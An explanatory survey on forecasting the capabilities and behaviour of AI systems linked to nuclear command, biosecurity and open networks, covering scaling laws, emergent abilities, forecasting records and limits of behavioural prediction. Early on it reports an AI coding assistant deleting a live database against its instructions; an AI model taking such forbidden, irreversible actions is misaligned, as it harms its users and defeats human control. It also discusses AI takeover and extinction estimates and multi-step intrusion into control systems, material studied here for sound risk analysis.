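# Predicting the behaviour of advanced AI systems connected to nuclear command, biosecurity systems and open networks

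## What it means to predict an AI system, and what such systems are connected to

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as answering questions, writing programs or interpreting images. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s are large language models. They learn from enormous collections of text to predict how a passage continues, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions. Many now work as agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

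Governments and companies have begun to connect AI to critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, communications and defence whose failure would endanger many lives or the working of a society. They need some idea of what the AI will do once it is connected. For most machinery, people can rely on long experience with similar machines. Highly capable, autonomous AI systems are too new for anyone to have much experience with them, and in some of the places where people want to use them, a single error could be catastrophic.

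### Three questions

Predicting an AI system can mean predicting its capabilities, its behaviour or the consequences of that behaviour. Capabilities are what the system can do when someone directs it well at a task. Behaviour is what it does in a given situation, which its capabilities limit but do not determine. The consequences depend on both the system and everything around it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted a live business database although its instructions forbade this. A capability test would have shown that the assistant could run database commands, but not whether it would run that one against instructions. The damage also depended on factors outside the model, such as whether anyone kept a backup or had to approve deletions.

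### Averages and single cases

A system can be predictable on average even when its performance on a given occasion is not. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field, describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but fail in different conditions. One gets worse as roads become more winding, so a simple curve fitted to that variable gives a good forecast for any trip. Another gets worse in fog and is just as easy to forecast. Two of the six fail so irregularly across roads and weather that a forecaster would need a far more complicated formula, if one exists at all. The owner of a thousand such cars can still estimate how many trips will go well this year, provided the mix of roads and weather stays the same, but a passenger about to drive into the mountains learns very little from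 that estimate.

Rabanser and colleagues measured something similar in real agents. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, then averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and its score falls towards 0 as its success rate approaches 50%. Two agents that both succeed in 60% of runs can therefore score very differently. If one solves the same six tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other four, it scores 1, and the user knows which tasks to give it. If the other solves every task in three runs out of five, it scores 0.04, and the user has no basis for choosing between tasks.

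All 15 models in the study, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, had low consistency. Even recent models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not reliably improve on both test sets. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The tasks came from web research and simulated customer service, which are a small part of what agents do but are ordinary jobs.

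*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets the target of anticipating, before a system runs, whether its outcome will be valid, for instance correct or safe. Even a good explanation after the event does not meet this target. A forecaster does not have to foresee every word or step, because people use AI partly to get results they could not have produced themselves, and a system whose every output they knew beforehand would be of little use.

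### Why a trained model is harder to predict than a programmed machine

An engineer who programs a pump controller writes a rule that opens the valve when the pressure passes a set value. A colleague can read the rule and work out what the controller will do at any pressure. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. Training adjusts its parameters, which may number in the trillions, until its predictions fit the data. The model's behaviour depends on all those parameters together, and nobody can read off from them what it will do. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is odd, because a neural network, the mathematical structure underneath such a model, consists entirely of mathematics and code, so every step is in principle open to exact analysis.

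Chance comes in too. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software takes the most probable option every time. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still saw runs diverge. Computers round numbers as they go, and tiny differences can creep in with the order of the operations, which may itself depend on how many other requests the server is handling. (Models that reason at length before answering offered no temperature setting, so ordinary sampling may explain part of their variation.)

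An AI system also includes what developers put around the model, such as a system prompt that gives it standing instructions and tools that let it search the web or run code. If a developer changes one of these, the system's behaviour may change even though the model stays the same. The wording of a request can also matter. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased tasks without altering their meaning, many models did worse, although most of them handled deliberately injected technical faults well.

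Sooner or later, the developer also replaces the model with a new version. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of a new weapon in advance. Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that updates and further training undercut the premise that one such review is enough.

What a model learns also depends on the situations in its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Nguyen cites the well-known example of image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The classifiers have learned to use grass as a clue, which a high score on ordinary photographs of cows would not reveal. There is also no generally reliable way to tell when an input falls outside the range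 of a network's training data.

### The predictability problem

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting difficulty the predictability problem. It defines predictability as how far anyone can tell in advance what a system will do, including correct outcomes as well as mistakes. An output may follow logically from the way a system works even if no one could have foreseen it at the time of deployment. In a hypothetical case, a planning system told to find the fastest route for a convoy might return one that crosses a neighbouring country, because that route is the fastest and not because of a bug.

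They argue that design, development and deployment involve so many choices that nobody can account for every source of error or emergent behaviour. Even if somebody could, they add, an error-free system may still produce formally correct but unwanted outcomes once it is in use. If that is right, better debugging would reduce the problem but not end it. Drinkall, who considers the same problem in language models used for military planning, accepts that some unpredictability may be inherent but thinks thorough evaluation can reduce it.

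Taddeo and colleagues propose governing the people and the machine together as a team. They would adapt a principle from British safety regulation known as ALARP, under which an operator reduces a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, and they would accept less risk for graver decisions. They concede that such a framework would not be sufficient alone. An operator has to estimate a risk before judging it low enough, and the estimate leaves out outcomes that nobody foresaw.

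### Theory, tests and experience

Engineers usually trust a system because they have a theory of how it works, because they have tested it, or because similar systems have a long record of use. All three reasons apply to an airliner. The theory for a new autonomous AI is limited. Engineers can predict some quantities, such as a model's average prediction error, which scaling laws relate to its size, data and computing power. But they often cannot specify in advance the conditions under which a network will stay reliable. Nguyen concludes that testing and monitoring substitute for prior understanding in AI, whereas in aeronautics they build on it.

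An AI system can be predictable even if the theory behind it is limited. Medicine gets reliable results from treatments that doctors only partly understand. But a drug remains the same molecule for decades while evidence about it accumulates, whereas a new model may replace an AI model within months. Developers can test a new model thoroughly before release, but testing tends to miss very rare failures and failures in situations nobody thought to include. A record of use is harder to get, and someone has to predict how far one version's record applies to the next.

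### The reference-class problem

When a subject has no track record, a forecaster can use a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. Insurers do this with every new customer by looking at past accidents among drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same kind of car. But any case belongs to many reference classes, and its probability changes with the class the forecaster picks. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this affects people who define probability as a frequency, and that others, including those who treat it as a degree of belief, face their own versions of the problem.

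Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates for cars might vary by only 20% or so with the choice of data. Estimation is harder for large construction projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises planners to find a class of past projects large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the projects resemble the new one. It warns that this is harder when a project involves new technology, and that forecasting from past projects can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. Both warnings apply to an autonomous AI in critical infrastructure.

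*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for estimating the probability that AI more capable than people will cause human extinction by 2070. They include species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, the effects of earlier inventions, and defects in consumer products. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines these classes.

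Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers of this kind should not guide public policy. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a theory, they argue, and for extinction through AI there is neither. They contrast asteroids, where astronomers have thousands of small impacts to count and a physical relationship between the energy of an impact and its frequency. Freitas-Groff defends reference classes as a place to start. Some are more plausible than others, and it is useful to see which analogy a person has to accept to reach a high number or a low one. (The human effect on other animals pushes the estimate up.)

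The objection is strongest for extinction, the event furthest from anything on record. Many questions about AI in infrastructure concern events with closer precedents. If an agent sorts thousands of maintenance requests a month, its operator can soon count the failures, but an AI that helps to interpret an apparent nuclear attack may face that situation only once. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) draw a related distinction between estimating the probability of a single case and making predictions about many cases at once.

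### What older technologies can teach

Other fields offer useful partial analogies. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and other industries judge reliability and found four recurring demands. A system should behave the same way under the same conditions, degrade gracefully when conditions worsen, detect when it is likely to fail, and keep the harm within bounds when it does. American aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

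The requirements for safety-critical software apply to AI better than the methods for meeting them do. Flight-critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which today's AI agents do not. Software engineers also verify a program against a specification of what it should do, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that no such specification exists for a general-purpose AI.

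Nuclear weapons are the other common comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which came out of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, calls the comparison informative but incomplete. The lessons that carry over are mostly about people and organisations. In a background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, traces some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, to misperception, poor communication and organisational failings more than to the weapons themselves. The United States vets the people who work with its nuclear weapons, and Panda would apply the same principle wherever AI is used in sensitive work.

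Controls on nuclear materials are a poor model for controlling AI. Inspectors can account for enriched uranium and plutonium, and they know roughly how much a weapon needs, but nobody knows how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous. Private firms build AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and kept exclusive control of them. The effects of nuclear weapons are also comparatively well understood, while participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. These are expert opinions, and they can't be used to derive a failure rate for an AI system. They are more useful for deciding how to staff and supervise one.

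### Three kinds of infrastructure

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is made up of the sensors, links, people and procedures that carry warnings to a country's leaders and orders to its nuclear forces. AI could be used in many NC3 functions, from watching for missile launches to routine maintenance, with very different risks. No country has ever had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so there are no data on the most important case.

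Biosecurity systems are meant to prevent, detect or contain dangerous biological events. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare requested sequences with those of known pathogens, and health agencies watch for signs of an outbreak. An error may go unnoticed for weeks, and a pathogen the system missed can multiply in that time.

Open networks, above all the internet, are networks that almost anyone can join. Many connect, directly or through office computers, to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. An agent on such a network reads messages and files from strangers, some of them hostile, and the commands it sends may set machinery in motion.

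### Three roles

In an advisory role, an AI informs a person who then decides. American presidents have the Black Book, a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions. In another paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology imagines replacing it in stages: the same pages on a tablet, then links to databases, then a display that infers what the president is trying to ask, and finally an AI adviser that recommends courses of action.

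An AI in a gatekeeping role decides what passes through. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a filter in front of a publicly available model. The filter predicts from a user's request whether the model's answer would break safety rules, and rejects the request if so. Such a filter can block harmless requests or admit harmful ones, and may do either without anyone seeing the case.

An AI in an acting role changes the world directly. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated command system called Perimetr. Long writes that once it was active and certain conditions held, it would enable a nuclear launch with no further action by the leadership. Perimetr was algorithmic rather than a modern trained model, but it had the same role that an acting AI would have.

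Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it must be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because somebody checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. A system can also drift from one role towards another. Each of Long's steps away from the Black Book could seem reasonable given the step before, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. The Federation of American Scientists calls this kind of drift function creep, and would require new review, testing and authorisation before a support tool moves closer to the decision.

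## Forecasting what a new system will be able to do

An agency that wants to connect an AI to a warning system or a water plant often has to plan before the model exists, because buying and certifying equipment can take years and a new model may arrive within months. It therefore needs a forecast of what future models will be able to do. Developers need one too, because they commit large sums to a training run before they know what it will produce. To make the forecast, they train small models, measure how performance changes with size, and extend the trend to larger models.

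### Scaling laws

The best-established trend is the scaling law, a fitted formula for a model's average prediction error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which in plain letters is

L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

L is the loss, the model's average error at predicting text. To measure it, researchers take text the model has not seen, note the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The number of parameters is p, and d is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs.

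The exponents a and b determine how quickly returns diminish. If a were 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the second term. The computing power needed for training grows with p times d, because the network processes every example. If b were also 0.3 and the developer split the computing budget optimally between parameters and data, a hundredfold increase in that budget would halve the avoidable loss, L − E.

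Forecasting even average error requires care. In the two most influential studies, Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the first result trained their models on too little data. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the trouble on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment should be. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it forecast poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that small errors compound over longer extrapolations, and the largest models have thousands of times more parameters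 than any in their experiment.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss over every kind of text, but the agency wants to know whether the model can do one particular job, such as writing a working program for a pump controller. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full account of this contrast, although other researchers had already made the separate points. Loss followed the fitted curve closely over several orders of magnitude, and performance on many tasks improved on average as loss fell, but some skills appeared abruptly.

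An ability can improve abruptly as models get larger. In GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would give 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Google's program-writing models barely improved over a roughly hundredfold increase in size. Then a doubling from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of programs that solved the problem from 6% to 13%.

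Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather. A model's average performance is easier to predict than a specific skill, just as a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. A model can gain the ability to do three-digit addition while its average performance barely changes, because addition is such a small part of what it does with text.

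People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. An agency that buys a general model for one purpose also gets its other abilities.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call these sudden skills emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Arithmetic performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA, and better training data may lower the threshold.

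Wei and colleagues describe a case in which experts misjudged why a model failed. The Word in Context test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had proposed.

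In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggested in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump may instead come from the researcher's choice of metric. If an addition problem is marked correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none. According to Quanta Magazine, when they rescored addition problems to give partial credit, they found that the models had improved gradually.

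Suppose a model earns a point on a 50-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability q^50.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 steps right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

Researchers who record only complete answers see almost no progress until accuracy on single steps passes 0.90, and then a leap, even though single-step accuracy has been improving steadily.

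Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored close to chance. They nevertheless considered the metric an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on classification tests, where the model makes a single choice and partial credit is not possible. The improving loss also did not let them predict the model size at which the score would jump. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all. For example, training the same model several times from different random starting points can produce two groups, one with the skill and one without it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these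 abilities as contested.

Even if every jump came from the metric, an operator could not dismiss it, because many real tasks are all or nothing. A program that restarts a power station after a blackout has to get the whole sequence right. Similarly, if taking over a control computer requires 50 steps, an intruder has to complete all of them. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 per step would almost always fail, while one with 0.99 would succeed more often than not.

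Step-by-step scores give earlier warning than scores on complete answers, but forecasts based on them are sensitive to small errors. A forecaster who expects a success rate of 0.97 per step when the true rate is 0.99 will predict success in 22% of attempts instead of 60%.

### Predicting success on particular tasks

Some researchers try to forecast scores on particular tests in two stages, first predicting the model's loss from its size and training data, then predicting the score from the loss. This works best when plotting the score against a simple transformation of the loss gives a straight line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found such a line for only 18 (39%). On the others, scores either fell as models improved, rose before falling, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

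The result for a given task could also change with the details of the experiment. Scores on Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean line in one study and an irregular path in another. Among other differences, the second study gave the models fewer answers to choose from. The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better techniques may improve on it. For now, they advise checking that a trend exists for a particular task before relying on it.

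Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 experiments. A developer who has tested one model can therefore infer a good deal about the abilities of another with the same loss, but less about those of a model whose loss is lower than any earlier model's.

Another kind of forecast predicts how an existing model will perform on a task nobody has tried it on. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with written rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences a question demands. They ran 15 models on these questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale, defined as the level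 of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, for example, will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to estimate its probability of answering a question correctly, based on the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They judged the forecasts using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Perfect forecasts would score 1. Using a model's average score as the forecast for every question would score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

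| What the forecaster had not seen before | AUROC | Average error of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are strong results for individual questions. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a forecasting accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is close to the AUROC that the 2025 paper gives for the two models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), so it would be risky to read it as the share of correct forecasts on unfamiliar tasks.

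The decline from 0.84 to 0.75 results from distribution shift. It was largest for models that reason at length before answering, whose scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in their questions, which cover some combinations of demands poorly and include few hard enough for the best models. If they are right, a broader set of questions would help. Their questions also include few tests of agents that act over many steps, and the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, is well behind the best systems of late 2026. Nguyen argues more generally that regularities in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that physicists measure on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit.

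### Abilities added after training

A forecast based on parameters, data and loss describes a model at the end of training. Its capabilities after that also depend on how people run it.

Tools are the simplest addition to a model. A small language model that cannot add three-digit numbers can still give the right sum by sending them to a calculator. Similarly, a model connected to a database doesn't need to store the contents itself if it can search them and read the result.

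Longer running time helps because the model can work in stages. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more, so researchers who tested only small models would have seen no benefit. Developers have since trained models to reason this way. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, these models still answered some questions correctly when picking out the relevant information was very demanding, while the other models' performance mostly levelled off.

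Extra time also lets an agent check its work. In the 50-step task, an agent with 90% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 200 attempts. If it uses the same model but reviews every step and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its accuracy rises to 99% and it succeeds 60% of the time.

Teams of agents can divide a job between them, check one another or make many attempts at once. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. The gain is smaller if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may. Repeated attempts also help only if the successful one can be recognised. That is easy when a computer can check a mathematical proof, or when an attacker sees that a password has worked. It is much harder when several agents give conflicting interpretations of an ambiguous radar signal.

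In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, some 10,000 agents had worked it out in 88 hours. Testing one agent for an afternoon would have been a poor guide to what so many could do together over several days.

### The record of capability forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes specific predictions and later grades them, so its record is unusually easy to check. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described how AI might advance through 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the forecast quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests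 the ability to fix faults in real software, to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. Their prediction for OpenAI's annualised revenue was too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had been extrapolating the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had serious weaknesses, since nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They added other methods, and their dates changed only slightly.

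A much larger revision followed within three months. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

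One such surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, because events with a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times. The estimate of the speed-up also has a wide range. But these forecasters are specialists with a detailed model and recent data, and they overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026. They looked for the cause of the second error but reached no firm conclusion.

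The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). One reason was AI's progress in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This progress is good evidence about AI research, much of which also gives quick feedback, but weaker evidence about work such as investigating an unusual outbreak, where the right answer may take weeks to emerge or never become clear.

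Some forecasters still expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a November debate about an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that this process would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical of such rapid self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks an AI that can take over AI research is possible in 2027 but less likely than not. Mowshowitz notes that when growth is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can shift the predicted dates a lot.

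Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates both fall within the service life of equipment that an agency buys to last 20 years. Neither forecast includes a date for when a model will be able to reprogram a particular pump controller.

### What an approval covers

An operator who approves an AI system is relying on the abilities that one version showed in tests, with a particular set of tools, a limit on running time and a certain number of copies at work. Suppose a water company lets an agent sort maintenance requests, and considers this safe partly because the agent cannot write working programs for its pumps. The next version may be able to. The company might not notice, because the agent would go on sorting requests as before. The old version could also gain the ability if an engineer gave it a programming tool or let it work overnight. (A new version may also use the abilities it shares with the old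 one differently.)

The company can partly address this by naming the version, tools and limits in the approval and retesting when any of them changes. It also needs the supplier to keep the old version running during retesting. If testing takes longer than the time between releases, the company will always be running either an outdated version or one it has not finished testing.

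## Predicting what a system will do in situations it has not met

Even a complete list of a system's abilities is not enough to predict its behaviour. Suppose two pumps fail on the same night and the engineer on call does not answer. The water company's maintenance agent is able to wait, ring somebody else or restart a pump itself, but nobody has seen it in this situation. To guess what it will do, the company can reason from the agent's goal, its past behaviour, or whatever the company can read of its internal workings.

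### Foreseeing moves and foreseeing results

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, found it hard to write about characters far more intelligent than he was. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that human forecasts would break down once such minds existed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave an example from chess in 2008. A spectator who could predict every move of a far stronger player could play those moves and would be just as strong. But a spectator who can't predict the moves can still predict with great confidence that the stronger player will beat an amateur. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the point about predicting moves into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be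 equally intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

The proof concerns someone who predicts every decision unaided, and most useful predictions are easier than that. A beginner with a copy of a chess program can run it on a position before the game and write down the move it will play. Even without the copy, a beginner can predict the move when only one is legal, and can predict that a grandmaster will not give away a queen for nothing. The water company needs predictions of this modest kind. It doesn't have to know the order in which the agent will handle tonight's requests, provided it can be sure that the agent will leave the chlorine dosing alone. (A copy of the agent helps too, but only with situations that somebody has thought of and can describe accurately.)

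The optimistic half also has a weakness, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the system's goal. A spectator knows what a chess player is trying to achieve because the rules define winning, but nobody writes a goal into a language model in that way, so a forecaster has to infer it from the model's behaviour. A forecaster who predicts the result correctly may also know little about the means. In the example imagined by Taddeo and colleagues, where a planning system routed a convoy through a neighbouring country, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that the convoy would reach its destination without foreseeing the route.

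### What undecidability rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the theory of computation to argue that no program can decide in general whether another program will harm people. Suppose there were such a program, called Harm, which took any program and its input and always gave the right answer. For any program T, we could then build a new program that runs T in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so we could use Harm to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program, so Harm cannot exist.

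The reasoning is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. Anyone can check that a program which prints the date and stops is harmless. Engineers have proved much more about particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

Engineers can also restrict the programs they use. If the surrounding software stops an agent after a fixed number of steps, they know it will finish. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each word fragment, and operators can limit the number of fragments. With the random draws fixed, they can find out what the model will produce for any single input by running it.

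In practice, it is hard to prove that an AI system will not cause harm because it has so many possible inputs. If a request is 1,000 fragments long and each fragment can be any of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible requests. A proof would have to cover all of them without running the model on each, and it would need an exact definition of harm. Engineers may be able to give one for a valve, such as a pressure above which it must stay shut, and a few lines of ordinary code can then enforce that rule whatever the AI does. Nobody has such a definition for advice to a president. Undecidability explains neither difficulty, and an operator considering one particular system with a limited running time can mostly ignore it.

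### Inferring the next decision from past ones

If operators are uncertain of a system's goal and cannot obtain a general proof, they still have the record of its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows exactly how much an observer can infer from such a record.

One way to predict an agent's behaviour is to treat it as acting on a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that predict what will follow from each decision. This assumes only that the AI acts as if it had such a model, not that it literally contains one. The observer cannot see the world model but has three advantages. First, the agent always takes the decision that its world model rates highest. Second, the agent is grounded, which means that its world model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where people have watched it. Third,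 the observer has measured the quality of the results there on a scale from 0 to 1, and this quality is what the agent is trying to maximise.

The agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would not be best under any world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

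The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients have either high or low blood pressure, and each treatment has either a good or a poor result. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart. The AI has correctly learned the effects of both treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to high. World models A and B in the table make different predictions about what the drug will do.

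| Patient type (20% each) | Usual blood pressure | Treatments that work without the drug | Treatments that work with the drug, model A | Treatments that work with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | Low | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | Low | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |

Without the drug, models A and B both predict that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1 whichever model it has. With the drug, model A predicts a success rate of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while model B predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An AI with model A will therefore keep prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0. The doctors cannot tell which model their AI has from data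 on patients without the drug, however much they collect.

A and B agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway, but differ about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with high blood pressure.

Theorem 1 turns this into a general test. Suppose an outside change fixes some variable at a new value, and the agent faces a particular context, such as a patient's age. For a decision d, let u(d) be the average result among observed cases that had both the context and the new value. Let s(d) be the share of all observed cases that had both, and t(d) the share that had the new value. The observer can rule out decision e if, and only if, some other decision d satisfies

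u(d)·s(d) / (s(d) + 1 − t(d)) > (u(e)·s(e) + 1 − t(e)) / (s(e) + 1 − t(e))

When there is no context to consider, s equals t and the test becomes

u(d)·t(d) > u(e)·t(e) + 1 − t(e)

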